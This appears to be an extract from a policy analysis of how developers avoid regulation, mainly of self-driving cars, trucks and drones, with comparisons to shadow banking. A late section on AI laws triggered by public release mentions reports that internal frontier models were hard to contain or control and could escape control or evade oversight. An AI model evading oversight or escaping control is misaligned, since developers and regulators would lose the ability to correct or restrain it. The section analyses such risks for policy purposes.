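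Aurora has gone furthest. It began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in the spring of 2025. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat, and Aurora agreed, though it said the person would not be driving. The company reported 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025 and no crashes caused by its system. By the 3/*n* rule, that record rules out only at-fault crash rates above about one per 33,000 miles. Paccar's request shows that a company in a permissive state still has to satisfy its suppliers, and Jalopnik notes that insurers are likely to be demanding as well.

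Going to Texas probably didn't make the testing more dangerous than it would have been in a California with no rule. Jalopnik describes the Texas highways where the trucks run as mostly empty and flat, with good visibility. The road between Dallas and Houston is busier, but it is still easier for a truck to drive itself there than on a Los Angeles freeway. If the trucks had caused a serious crash, Texans would have borne a risk that Californians had refused, but that objection is more about fairness than total harm.

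Jenkins reported that driverless trucking was expanding quickly by August 2026. California's opening is too recent to show whether the ban kept the companies away. The mileage requirement for heavy trucks and the Teamsters' lawsuit made a quick return unlikely. If the companies bring their testing to California over the next few years, the ban was probably a large part of why they left, but if they stay in Texas, freight routes and customers probably mattered more.

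### Amazon's delivery drones

Amazon's drone testing is a clearer case of a company moving work abroad because of a limit. In 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred commercial drone flights unless a company had special permission. That December, Amazon warned the agency that it would move more of its research on drone delivery abroad if it could not test outdoors in the United States. The Guardian reported in March 2015 that Amazon was flying drones at a site in British Columbia, close to the US border, with the Canadian government's approval.

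That same month Paul Misener, an Amazon policy executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had just approved a drone the company no longer tested, because it had developed newer designs while it waited. He said no other country had made Amazon wait more than a month or two. In 2016 the company reached an agreement with Britain's aviation regulator to test flights beyond the operator's line of sight, which the FAA's new rules generally prohibited. Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer near Cambridge that December.

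There is little sign that moving these flights abroad made them more dangerous. Canada had licensed the flights at the rural site, where few people could be hurt, so they were barely field deployment. The Cambridge trial began with two customers. Amazon mostly gained time by leaving, since regulators in both countries still decided what it could fly.

Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Amazon's drones had crashed five times in four months at its test site in Pendleton, Oregon, where they were flying with U.S. permission, and that one crash started a brush fire. There are no comparable crash counts from Canada or England, so the rates can't be compared, but the Oregon crashes suggest that an immature drone is hazardous wherever it flies.

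### Developers that stayed, and other reasons to go

Most developers facing California's permit rule accepted it. Uber became the 26th permit holder in March 2017, and by January 2019 the DMV had approved 62 permits for testing with a safety driver, according to the NTSB. The number grew while Arizona required almost nothing. It has since fallen to 36, but companies have also merged or closed, and another developer has bought Uber's self-driving unit. Permits are an imperfect measure of where companies work, because a firm can hold one and do most of its driving elsewhere, as Uber did.

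Pennsylvania offers stronger evidence that developers will put up with scrutiny. The state had no testing guidance when Uber was driving there before the Tempe crash. In July 2018, influenced by the crash, it introduced a voluntary permit. All six developers testing there applied, and the state asked each for more documents or explanations before approving its application. State officials told the NTSB that companies wanted the permit as a stamp of approval.

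Uber moved toward the stricter states after the crash. Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona, and the company closed its operation there and planned to concentrate on Pittsburgh and San Francisco, according to Auto Rental News. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that California had told Uber it would need a new permit and would have to address the crash investigations. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in the car, although Pennsylvania's rules did not require the second person at that speed.

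Companies that did go to Arizona or Texas had other reasons as well:

- Weather: Google tested in California for six years before adding Austin, rainy Kirkland in Washington State, and Phoenix, as Fortune (2016) reported. It wanted variety as well as sunshine. Much early testing took place in warm, sunny states because the cars coped better there, according to Axios' *States are sewing a patchwork of AV regulations*.
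- Terrain: Nuro, which makes delivery robots, praised the weather and topography of Scottsdale, and the welcome it got from the mayor, in GPEC's *Greater Phoenix Autonomous Vehicles Ecosystem* (2019). GPEC promotes the region to businesses, so it had every reason to talk about the climate.
- Predictable rules: Drive.ai, a shuttle company based in Silicon Valley, launched in Texas because its chief executive saw the state as a middle way between strict California and lax Arizona, Axios reported. Texas had written clear rules and stopped its cities from adding their own.

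Drive.ai's choice suggests that some developers are not looking for the state with the loosest rules. Smith made the same point about companies that chose California for its certainty.

There is little good statistical evidence on this question. The NTSB noted in 2019 that no comprehensive studies had measured how well state testing rules worked. To isolate the effect of rules on where companies test, researchers would need each company's miles by state, before and after a rule changed, and a way to account for weather, freight routes and where its engineers are based. California's monthly mileage reports will supply part of this data, but there will be no matching reports from states that don't require them.

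### When moving makes things more dangerous

On this evidence, a modest permit requirement rarely drives developers out. In the only case with a usable count, one of 21 companies left, and it came back. But bans and long waits pushed much of the testing of heavy trucks and Amazon's drones across a border. This fits the two-firm example's prediction, since a company avoids much more by moving when it can't work at home at all.

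Whether the move adds to the danger depends on the place and the company. A careful developer that tests on a quiet Texas highway or in a Canadian field may put fewer people at risk than it would have at home with no rule. The risk is more likely to rise when a company with poor internal safety checks moves somewhere with no outside checks and then expands quickly. Uber did this in Arizona, but it would have been nearly as dangerous in California if the state had not required permits.

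The worst effect of relocation may be on the destination's government, because a state that attracts companies by advertising its lack of rules has a reason not to add any. Members of Arizona's oversight committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without making anyone much safer, according to IEEE Spectrum. Twenty months after the crash, Arizona still had not changed its requirements for cars with a safety driver, so any other developer could have tested there under the same rules as Uber. Many states still have no risk-management requirements for testing, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

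A move can also give a developer the data it needs without giving regulators access to it. Uber collected everything its cars recorded in Tempe. Arizona asked for none of it, and California had no right to ask about cars driving in another state. With that data, both governments could have learned about the damaged cars and frequent takeovers before the crash, but they learned about them afterward from the press.

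## Do developers design products to fall outside the rules?

Uber trucked its cars away to get out from under California's permit rule. A company can often avoid a rule without moving, by changing the product, or how it describes the product, so that the rule no longer applies.

This is possible because a rule applies only when some condition is met, and regulators choose conditions they can check, such as an automation level, a type of company or a public launch. A product that falls just short of the condition avoids the whole rule, though it may be little safer than one that just meets it. A Level 2 car whose software can almost drive alone may be as risky as a Level 3 car, or riskier if its owner trusts it too much, but only the Level 3 car needs a California permit.

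A product can also fall outside a rule by accident. Most carmakers sell driver assistance because they can't yet build anything more automated. If a company sells the same product in places without the rule, the rule probably didn't shape it. Even a product designed to avoid a rule may be safer than what the company would have sold otherwise, since staying below the rule's threshold often means keeping a person in charge.

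### Tesla and the Level 3 line

Tesla holds California's entry-level permit, which allows testing with a safety driver, but barely uses it. According to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026), the company logged no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025, for the sixth straight year, and only 562 miles since 2016. Waymo logged more than 13 million miles and obtained seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides.

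Tesla's software nevertheless drives in California every day. Owners can use its driver-assistance product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Since July 2025 Tesla has also sold rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, under the name Robotaxi, in cars that run FSD with a human driver at the wheel. Pat Tsen, an official at the state's Public Utilities Commission, said in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*. Tesla has the same kind of permit as a limousine firm. Waymo and Zoox must report their trip locations, their mileage and every case of a car stuck for more than two minutes, but Tesla reports none of this to the commission.

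Tesla appears to classify its Bay Area service differently from the one it launched in Austin a month earlier, although until January 2026 both used Model Y cars, versions of the same software and a human minder in the front seat. Tesla reported the Austin crashes to NHTSA as crashes of an automated driving system, and in a February filing to the California commission, Tesla (2026) called Austin an autonomous service. In California it calls its cars Level 2. EVXL, however, reads the same filing as putting both services at Level 2. The company's own description matters a lot because the level depends on the system's design.

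In that filing, Tesla agreed with Lyft that Level 2 cars should stay outside the commission's program for autonomous vehicles because state law does not class them as autonomous. Tesla said it would accept reasonable rules for them in a separate proceeding. Waymo disagreed, Electrek (2025) reported. Waymo has a commercial interest in extending its reporting duties to a rival, but it also has a point, because a passenger who wants a cheap ride across San Francisco can choose either service, while only Waymo has to report to the state.

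### Learning from customers

Driver assistance gives Tesla much of the data a test fleet would. Unlike software running silently in the background, it steers in real traffic and has to respond to the results, and each time a driver takes over, the car may have made a mistake worth studying. A federal investigation of FSD covers about 3.2 million Teslas, according to EVXL. Tesla employs people to label road markings and other details in video from FSD-equipped cars, according to a letter to NHTSA from US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal that Markey's office (2026) published. So California's permit rule deprives Tesla of much less data than it would a company with no cars to sell.

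Tesla's customers supervise its software, but they are not trained safety drivers. The DMV gets crash reports from companies that pay trained people to watch their prototypes, but not from Tesla, which sells similar software to commuters. If the rules are meant to protect other people on the road while the software is immature, California's criterion for applying them puts the heavier duties on the companies that supervise more carefully.

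Tesla reported a record 236 crashes involving driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in November. The newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 950 crashes with airbag deployments from January to September, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. But the federal order requires a report whenever the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, whoever caused it, and use of FSD may have grown just as fast. NHTSA does not collect the mileage data needed to tell whether crashes rose faster than use.

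Tesla does publish rates, and says that a driver using FSD is seven times less likely to have an accident. The senators list several reasons to distrust its comparisons:

- Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compares them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones.
- It compares fairly new Teslas with the whole American fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
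- It counts a crash as FSD's only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. If the software steers toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel six seconds before hitting it, the crash goes down as the human's.

All three choices make the software look better, so its true advantage is probably smaller than sevenfold and may not exist. The senators don't offer a corrected figure. The evidence about one fault is firmer. NHTSA found nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD failed to detect that glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras and failed to warn the driver. Tesla sent out a software fix, but the agency concluded that it would have made a difference in only three of the nine.

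### Did California's rules cause Tesla's choice?

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, blames California, telling investors in October 2024 that the state had "quite a long regulatory approval process". Tesla later objected to requirements for testing on the state's own roads and for minimum mileages, and to "overly burdensome reporting requirements". Musk has also said that Tesla goes slowly because it is "paranoid about safety" when it enters new markets. Smith, who has advised the California DMV, told Reuters that Tesla implies "they are ready and regulators are not", but that the reverse is true.

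The mileage requirement can't explain much, because it took effect only in April 2026, after Tesla had gone six years without logging a mile. It also wouldn't delay the company for long now. Tesla had roughly 657 cars with drivers in the Bay Area by August, according to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026). If each drove about 76 miles under the testing permit, the fleet would reach 50,000 miles in a day. But Tesla would have to call the cars autonomous test vehicles and report their failures to the state. As with Uber, the reports look more burdensome than the permit.

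Tesla sells FSD across the country, including in states with no permit rule, so California's permit rule did not create its driver-assistance business. Tesla also kept human monitors in its Austin cars until January 2026, although Texas did not require California's sequence of permits. Until then, Tesla's software was probably a bigger obstacle to driverless operation than California's DMV.

Since then the rules seem to have mattered more. Tesla now runs cars without monitors in Texas and Florida but keeps drivers in its Bay Area cars. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reports that the vast majority of its robotaxis operate in those two states, which restrict them less than others do. Tesla avoids California's permits, which require a local testing record, but it will apply for permits when it likes the terms. In August 2026 Nevada authorized it to run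 up to 5,000 driverless cars around Las Vegas in its first year, five times as many as Waymo, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

This is regulatory arbitrage, but it is hard to say the rule backfired. Without it, Tesla's customers would still be using FSD, and several hundred Bay Area cars that now have drivers would probably have nobody at the wheel. California has, however, lost information and some control. In November the DMV was able to order Waymo off the freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*) because Waymo needs a DMV permit. A Tesla owner using FSD on the same freeway has no such permit for the DMV to restrict.

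Other laws, such as those against misleading customers, apply to driver assistance at any level of automation. In December 2025, a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed its older Autopilot system deceptively. Laws against deceptive marketing can change what a company calls its product, but they do little to show how often the product fails.

### Tesla's record in Austin

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin up to mid-January 2026 over an estimated 800,000 miles (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*), or one every 57,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000 (a 95 percent range). According to Tesla's own safety report, the average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so even the lowest rate in that range is more than twice the average driver's.

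That comparison is unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that people seldom report. The 14 include a car that backed into something at 1 mph and a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stationary. Teoh and colleagues found that 22 percent of Waymo's crashes were serious enough for the police. If the same were true of Tesla's, it would have about three such crashes, or one per 260,000 miles, close to the human rate in their study. But that share is probably too low for Tesla because its Austin service began just as NHTSA stopped requiring reports of trivial contacts. Tesla also withheld its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders could not sort them by severity. Even a low-speed crash may not be harmless. Tesla first listed a 2 mph collision with an SUV as property damage only, then updated the report to add that someone had gone to the hospital.

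Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22. Motorhead's tally of the federal data puts the driverless crashes at 24 by the end of September, over nearly 2 million miles:

| Period | Who was watching in the car | Crashes | Miles per crash | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | A Tesla monitor | 14 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Late January to September 2026 | Nobody | 24 | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

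The ranges overlap, so these figures do not show whether removing the monitors made the cars safer or more dangerous. They do suggest that Tesla lags behind Waymo, which files under the same federal order. Waymo submitted 68 crash reports for June 2026 and the weeks after, when it was driving about 17 million miles a month, or roughly one report per 250,000 miles.

Tesla's mileage figures don't support Motorhead's conclusion that its robotaxis are getting less safe. Motorhead bases that conclusion on driverless crashes, which rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and a million in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). If the miles grew steadily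 between those updates, the cars crashed about once every 56,000 miles up to the end of July and once every 100,000 miles over the next two months, though the counts are too small to prove an improvement. Some of the crashes also don't reflect on the software. In the two that Alvarez found in the June reports, a human driver hit a stationary Tesla.

Some of the crashes cast doubt on Tesla's level of automation. In five of the 43 crashes since July 2025, a remote operator was driving the car, and in four the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. The SAE standard separates remote assistance, in which a person advises the system, from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. These cars may well have reached the safe stop that Level 4 requires before the operator took over. Still, a car that regularly needs a remote driver when it gets stuck is closer to Level 2 than its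 label implies. Motorhead found no crashes involving a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that it wasn't clear whether the total included supervised driving, and nobody can use the figure to calculate a crash rate until Tesla reports supervised and autonomous miles separately.

### The Cybercab and the federal standards

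Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, involves a different regulatory trigger, in the federal design standards. Zoox asked for an exemption, but Tesla certified that the Cybercab, which has no brake pedal or mirrors, meets every standard that applies to it. The company began offering rides in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification the same day.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. The agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own determinations that some standards do not apply to the car. If any manufacturer may decide for itself that a rule about brake pedals doesn't cover a car without pedals, it can avoid the rule by removing the pedals, and the cap of 2,500 exempt vehicles would do little to limit deployment.

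Tesla may also simply have acted before the government updated its rules. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings to update its standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes.

The Cybercab had eight reported crashes within about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved the driverless version in Austin, and four involved a version with a steering wheel, pedals and a human supervisor, in Austin, Lehi in Utah, Philadelphia and Tampa. Tesla has no license to run driverless cars in Philadelphia, so the wheel and supervisor let it operate the Cybercab there, as a human driver does for its Bay Area service. Most of the crashes were minor, but the one in Tampa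 happened at 53 mph. Without mileage for either version, we can't tell from the even split which is safer.

### China lowers the trigger

China's government tightened control of driver assistance in response to a fatal crash. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 sedan was traveling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver assistance on when it reached a lane closed for roadworks. The car warned the driver, who took over, but it hit a concrete barrier seconds later, killing three university students. The system had nominally worked as a Level 2 system should, by handing control to the driver, but the driver had almost no time to react.

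Until then, Chinese carmakers had competed to get as close to Level 3 as they could, and some advertised "L2.9" systems, a level not on the SAE scale. In April 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in almost 60 industry representatives. It told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, to stop testing unfinished features on customers, and to get approval before sending new driver-assistance software to cars already on the road. In September the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which would require them to check that the driver is paying attention.

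Under these rules, carmakers can still sell driver assistance and collect data from it. The rules restrict using customers as testers, which is the part of the data race that puts other road users at risk. Carmakers also have less reason to stay below Level 3, because stopping at Level 2 no longer lets them escape scrutiny. In December 2025 the ministry approved China's first two Level 3 cars, for set stretches of road in Beijing and Chongqing.

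Requiring carmakers to get approval before changing their software delays fixes for faults, unless the regulator lets urgent repairs through quickly. China's approach also needs a ministry that can assess software updates from dozens of companies. NHTSA, as Smith describes it, could not take on that work without many more staff.

### When the trigger is the type of firm

Finance offers a better measurement of how much business a regulatory trigger can shift, because mortgage records show who made each loan. American banks face capital and supervision rules because they take deposits. A company that lends without taking deposits, often called a shadow bank, can offer the same mortgage under lighter rules.

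Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* that shadow banks' share of home loans rose from about 30 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2015. They asked how much of this growth came from tighter bank regulation after the financial crisis and how much from better technology, since online lenders grew fastest.

Buchak and colleagues estimated the effect of regulation using four changes that affected some banks more than others. Banks had to hold more capital, new rules made it more expensive for them to keep the right to collect payments on mortgages, many faced lawsuits over earlier lending, and in 2011 the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision and gave its banks to a stricter supervisor. Because different banks dominated different counties, some counties were more exposed to each change. Buchak and colleagues compared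 lending in more and less exposed counties before and after, a method called difference in differences, which removes the effect of anything that affected all counties alike, such as falling interest rates. Banks cut their lending more where the new burdens were heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

County comparisons show that regulation mattered but not how much of the national change it explains. To estimate that, Buchak and colleagues modeled how borrowers choose among lenders based on price and convenience, and asked how far shadow banks would have grown if only regulation or only technology had changed. In the model, regulation accounted for about 60 percent of the growth and technology for about 30 percent, or roughly 12 and 6 of the 20 points of market share that shifted to shadow banks.

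The 60 percent figure depends on how well the model describes borrowers' choices, but the county results point the same way without relying on the model. Technology also seems to have played a part. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, about $300 a year on a $200,000 loan, which suggests that customers were paying for convenience and not just choosing lower prices made possible by lighter rules.

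Banks lent less and firms the rules did not cover lent more, without any bank having to redesign anything. The same could happen in the Bay Area without Tesla planning it, if Waymo's obligations made its rides scarcer and passengers switched to cars with a driver and FSD. Studying only whether individual companies evade a rule would miss this kind of shift.

The study measures where lending went but not whether it became riskier. Shadow banks have no insured deposits, so their failures cost the deposit insurance fund nothing. But these lenders sold most of their loans soon after making them, many to buyers with government backing, so the public kept some of the risk. Whether total risk rose depends on how carelessly banks would have lent under the old rules, and the financial crisis suggests they might have been very careless.

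### When the trigger is public release

Some laws on AI models take effect when a developer offers a model to the public. A developer could avoid them by keeping its strongest model for its own staff, who could use it to write code and help build the next one. The worry is that such a model would have a lot of influence inside the company and little outside scrutiny.

The European Union's AI Act does not cover most of this activity. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, adds that the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes, these are not essential to a product or service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. A model that helps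 researchers draft experiments seems to be exempt, while one that runs part of a public chatbot is not. The status of a model that writes most of the chatbot's code is less clear.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

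| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Excluded, apart from testing in real-world conditions | The developer's published safety framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk |
| Internal use | Excluded if purely internal, under the conditions above | The framework must cover it, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the state receives regular summaries of the developer's assessments |
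| Public release | Documentation for all general-purpose models, plus risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful | A public report on the model |

SB 53 still does not let California stop a company from using a model internally. Developers send summaries of their own risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the law keeps these summaries out of public records. But a developer that never releases a model gains much less from staying silent under SB 53 than under the European law.

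A company probably would not hold back its best model just to avoid documentation. A leading model earns far more from customers than the paperwork costs, and a rival that releases first takes those customers. Tesla, by contrast, can stay below California's trigger and still sell its product. A release rule would push companies to keep models in-house only if its demands outweighed the lost income, as a long mandatory delay might.

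But developers may keep models internal for other reasons. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep the most capable future models for internal use only.

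OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back.

The employees reportedly cited danger as their reason, so the debate is not evidence that release-based laws are leading companies to keep models internal. It does make the gap in those laws more serious, because they impose the fewest requirements on models that a company considers too dangerous to release. Anthropic explained in its reply that an internal model may have access to the company's code and computers, and that the harm would spread beyond the company if thieves copied the model or it escaped control.

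Keeping a model internal also widens the gap between what its developer knows about it and what outsiders know. The developer loses the varied uses and complaints of millions of customers, which OpenAI has long given as a reason for releasing gradually, but it still sees how its own staff use the model every day. Regulators and independent researchers see nothing unless a law or the company gives them access. The model can also speed up work on its successor, so a limit that only delayed release would not stop this part of the race, and fewer people could monitor it.

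Moving the trigger to internal use could still leave room for relabeling. SB 53 calls for a developer to review its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define "extensively" by a number of employees, tasks or hours. A developer could therefore call months of daily use an extended test. A trigger based on training, such as the amount of computing power used, is harder to avoid this way, but it can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones that a company trained cheaply.

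## Do staged permits keep developers learning under supervision?

A company has less reason to leave a state or redesign its product if it can test the product and earn money from it under the state's rules. Regulators who use staged permits rely on this incentive. California has the longest record of staged permitting because companies have tested under its permits since 2014, and it rewrote its rules on April 28, 2026.

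### The steps in California

The first permit allows testing with a safety driver, who must have held a license for three years, have no recent record of causing an injury crash, and have gone ten years without a drunk-driving conviction. After 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 with nobody at the wheel, the company may apply for a deployment permit, which lets it run a service outside a testing program. Each threshold is 10,000 miles for a vehicle that can't exceed 25 mph and 500,000 miles for a truck of 10,001 pounds or more.

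An applicant must also describe its safety case. Under the California DMV's testing rules, the description should cover, among other things, how the company looks for unforeseen dangers, how long signals take to travel between a driverless car and its remote staff, and examples of safety problems that the company's own procedures caught. An applicant for a deployment permit also submits a year of crash reports and records of hard braking, system failures and stuck cars. DMV staff review all this and can bring in outside experts. Brooks complained that manufacturers would grade their own safety cases under the SELF DRIVE Act. California's process avoids that, although the DMV sees only a description of the case unless it asks for more.

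The DMV grants a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules do not define this term. Staff can therefore weigh evidence that a fixed formula would miss, but a company can meet every listed requirement and still not know whether it will get a permit.

To charge for driverless rides, a company then needs separate permission from the state's ride-hailing regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows how the two agencies divide the work. The DMV had already approved a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, for Waymo. On August 14, the commission approved Waymo's plan for keeping passengers safe in both.

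### Credit for miles in other states

At each permit step, truck developers may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 required miles outside California. They must give California reports on that driving, including miles, crashes, hard braking and system failures. A company such as Aurora, which hauls freight in Texas, could count recent Texas miles toward a California permit.

This partly fixes the problem that Uber's crash exposed, when neither Arizona's government nor California's had received the company's Arizona data. California still can't order a company to report what it does in Texas, but it can refuse to count the miles driven there until the company reports them. Developers also have less reason to choose one state over the other, because the same driving helps them in both.

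The rules give carmakers no such credit, so a robotaxi company with a long record in Phoenix starts from zero in California. That matters little to a company with a large fleet, which can drive 50,000 miles in days.

### Which changes need a new review

A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

- moving to a different automation level
- using a new type of road
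- operating in a new area
- raising its top speed by more than 15 mph
- dropping a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- adding a vehicle model
- changing its days or hours of operation

Each application requires an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles for a car or 250,000 for a truck. Up to 200,000 of the truck miles can come from other states. Covington advises companies to allow for the delay this causes when they plan changes.

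An applicant may state the fleet size it expects to run, but later growing from 200 cars to 20,000 in the same area does not by itself require a new application. The rules therefore do not cover the change most likely to lead to failures like those in the San Francisco blackout.

Ordinary software updates are not on the list either, although a large update could change a car's behavior more than longer hours would. This omission is easier to justify, because companies would take longer to fix faults if every update required 25,000 miles of testing. China's approval rule for driver assistance creates the same problem.

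### How long the steps took Waymo

Waymo obtained its seven approvals between 2014 and 2023. The state's rulemaking accounts for part of that time. Rules for testing with a safety driver took effect in September 2014, but California could not issue permits for testing without a safety driver until April 2, 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. No company, however good its cars were, could move on to driverless testing during those three and a half years.

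Billington (2018), in *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*, reported the company's permit on November 2, only seven months after the state began accepting applications. Waymo did not start charging for driverless rides in California until almost five years later. The state's process probably accounts for some of that time, but Waymo's driverless mileage around Phoenix was still small in 2020, although Arizona did not require these staged permits. If the permits had been the main obstacle, Waymo should have been much further ahead there by then.

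The delay in a recent expansion is easier to trace to the rules. The DMV approved a larger territory for Waymo on November 21, 2025, according to the company's map of its northern California area. Until then, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo could serve the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south. Waymo hoped to carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, but the ride-hailing regulator's letter came in August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision, assuming both concern the same expansion. Waymo had to supplement its filing, so the regulator may not be responsible for the whole delay.

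The delay did little to slow Waymo's learning because the company could continue its service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, where it was already giving more than a million rides a month. A nine-month wait would slow learning much more at a company with no service anywhere.

### Companies that left or never advanced

The number of companies with permits to test with a safety driver has fallen from 62 in 2019 to 36, and only six have permits to test without one. These counts don't measure how many companies the rules held back. Some of the companies that no longer hold permits merged or closed, and Tesla, which had no test miles for six years, was evidently not trying to reach testing without a safety driver.

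The mileage requirement is unlikely to explain why so few companies advanced. It took effect only in April 2026, and by then permit holders were together driving enough test miles each year to meet a 50,000-mile threshold 180 times. A few companies probably drove most of those miles, so the threshold could still be an obstacle for a small developer in future.

### Too expensive, or too weak to prove anything?

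Developers say the rules take time and money. Critics say that mileage thresholds prove little, and they are right that 50,000 miles without a crash is weak evidence of a low crash rate. Sidley reports that California is the only state to require a set number of test miles.

The fees are small for a carmaker, at $3,275 for a deployment application and $3,600 to test up to ten driverless cars. The 50,000 miles are also cheap. At an average of 20 mph they take 2,500 hours, so a safety driver who costs $60 an hour would add $150,000.

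Time is a bigger problem, especially for small companies. Waymo's national fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. A start-up with three cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need five and a half months for each 50,000-mile step, or 11 months for both. The DMV can then take 30 business days to tell an applicant whether a deployment application is complete, and another 30 to list corrections. The threshold could therefore protect Waymo from new competitors, even though meeting it proves little about Waymo.

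Applicants also objected to the safety case. Covington reports that California's version is broader than the definition in UL 4600, the industry standard that Koopman helped write, and that companies worried about outside reviewers seeing confidential material. The DMV kept the broad version and said contracts would protect confidentiality. But Kodiak, which had moved its truck testing to Texas, said the rules brought clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

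The best defense of the thresholds is that they force a company to produce other evidence while meeting them. Suppose a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles. Driving 50,000 miles would produce about 50 of these events, enough to estimate their rate to within about 28 percent. Reviewers could also examine all 50 for a common cause. This evidence helps only if hard braking predicts crashes well, and a developer could lower the count by making the car brake more gently than it should.

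A regulator may find 50,000 miles with detailed records more useful than 500,000 miles with only a crash count. California could reduce the burden on small companies by accepting fewer miles from those that provide more detailed records, as it already accepts out-of-state miles from truck developers that report on them.

### Restricting a permit without suspending it

When a fault affects only one kind of driving, a regulator that can only grant or revoke a permit must either let all of the company's driving continue or stop all of it. After its 2023 crash, Cruise lost permission to run any driverless cars in California. Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can instead restrict a company's fleet, area, hours or types of road, or require it to put a person back in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting a deployment permit, but can act immediately if it finds an imminent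 hazard. The company can request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

The freeway order against Waymo continued a problem that began in the spring. Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on May 18, 2026, and the company paused its freeway service. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, writes that Waymo filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incursions. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the service's return on July 29.

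About three months later, on November 5, three Waymo cars entered the closure on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it. The DMV restricted Waymo on November 11. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order applies to both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

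Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman called the incursions "recurring" and said they came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo's own recall report includes a dozen or more incursions, so the DMV's description fits better.

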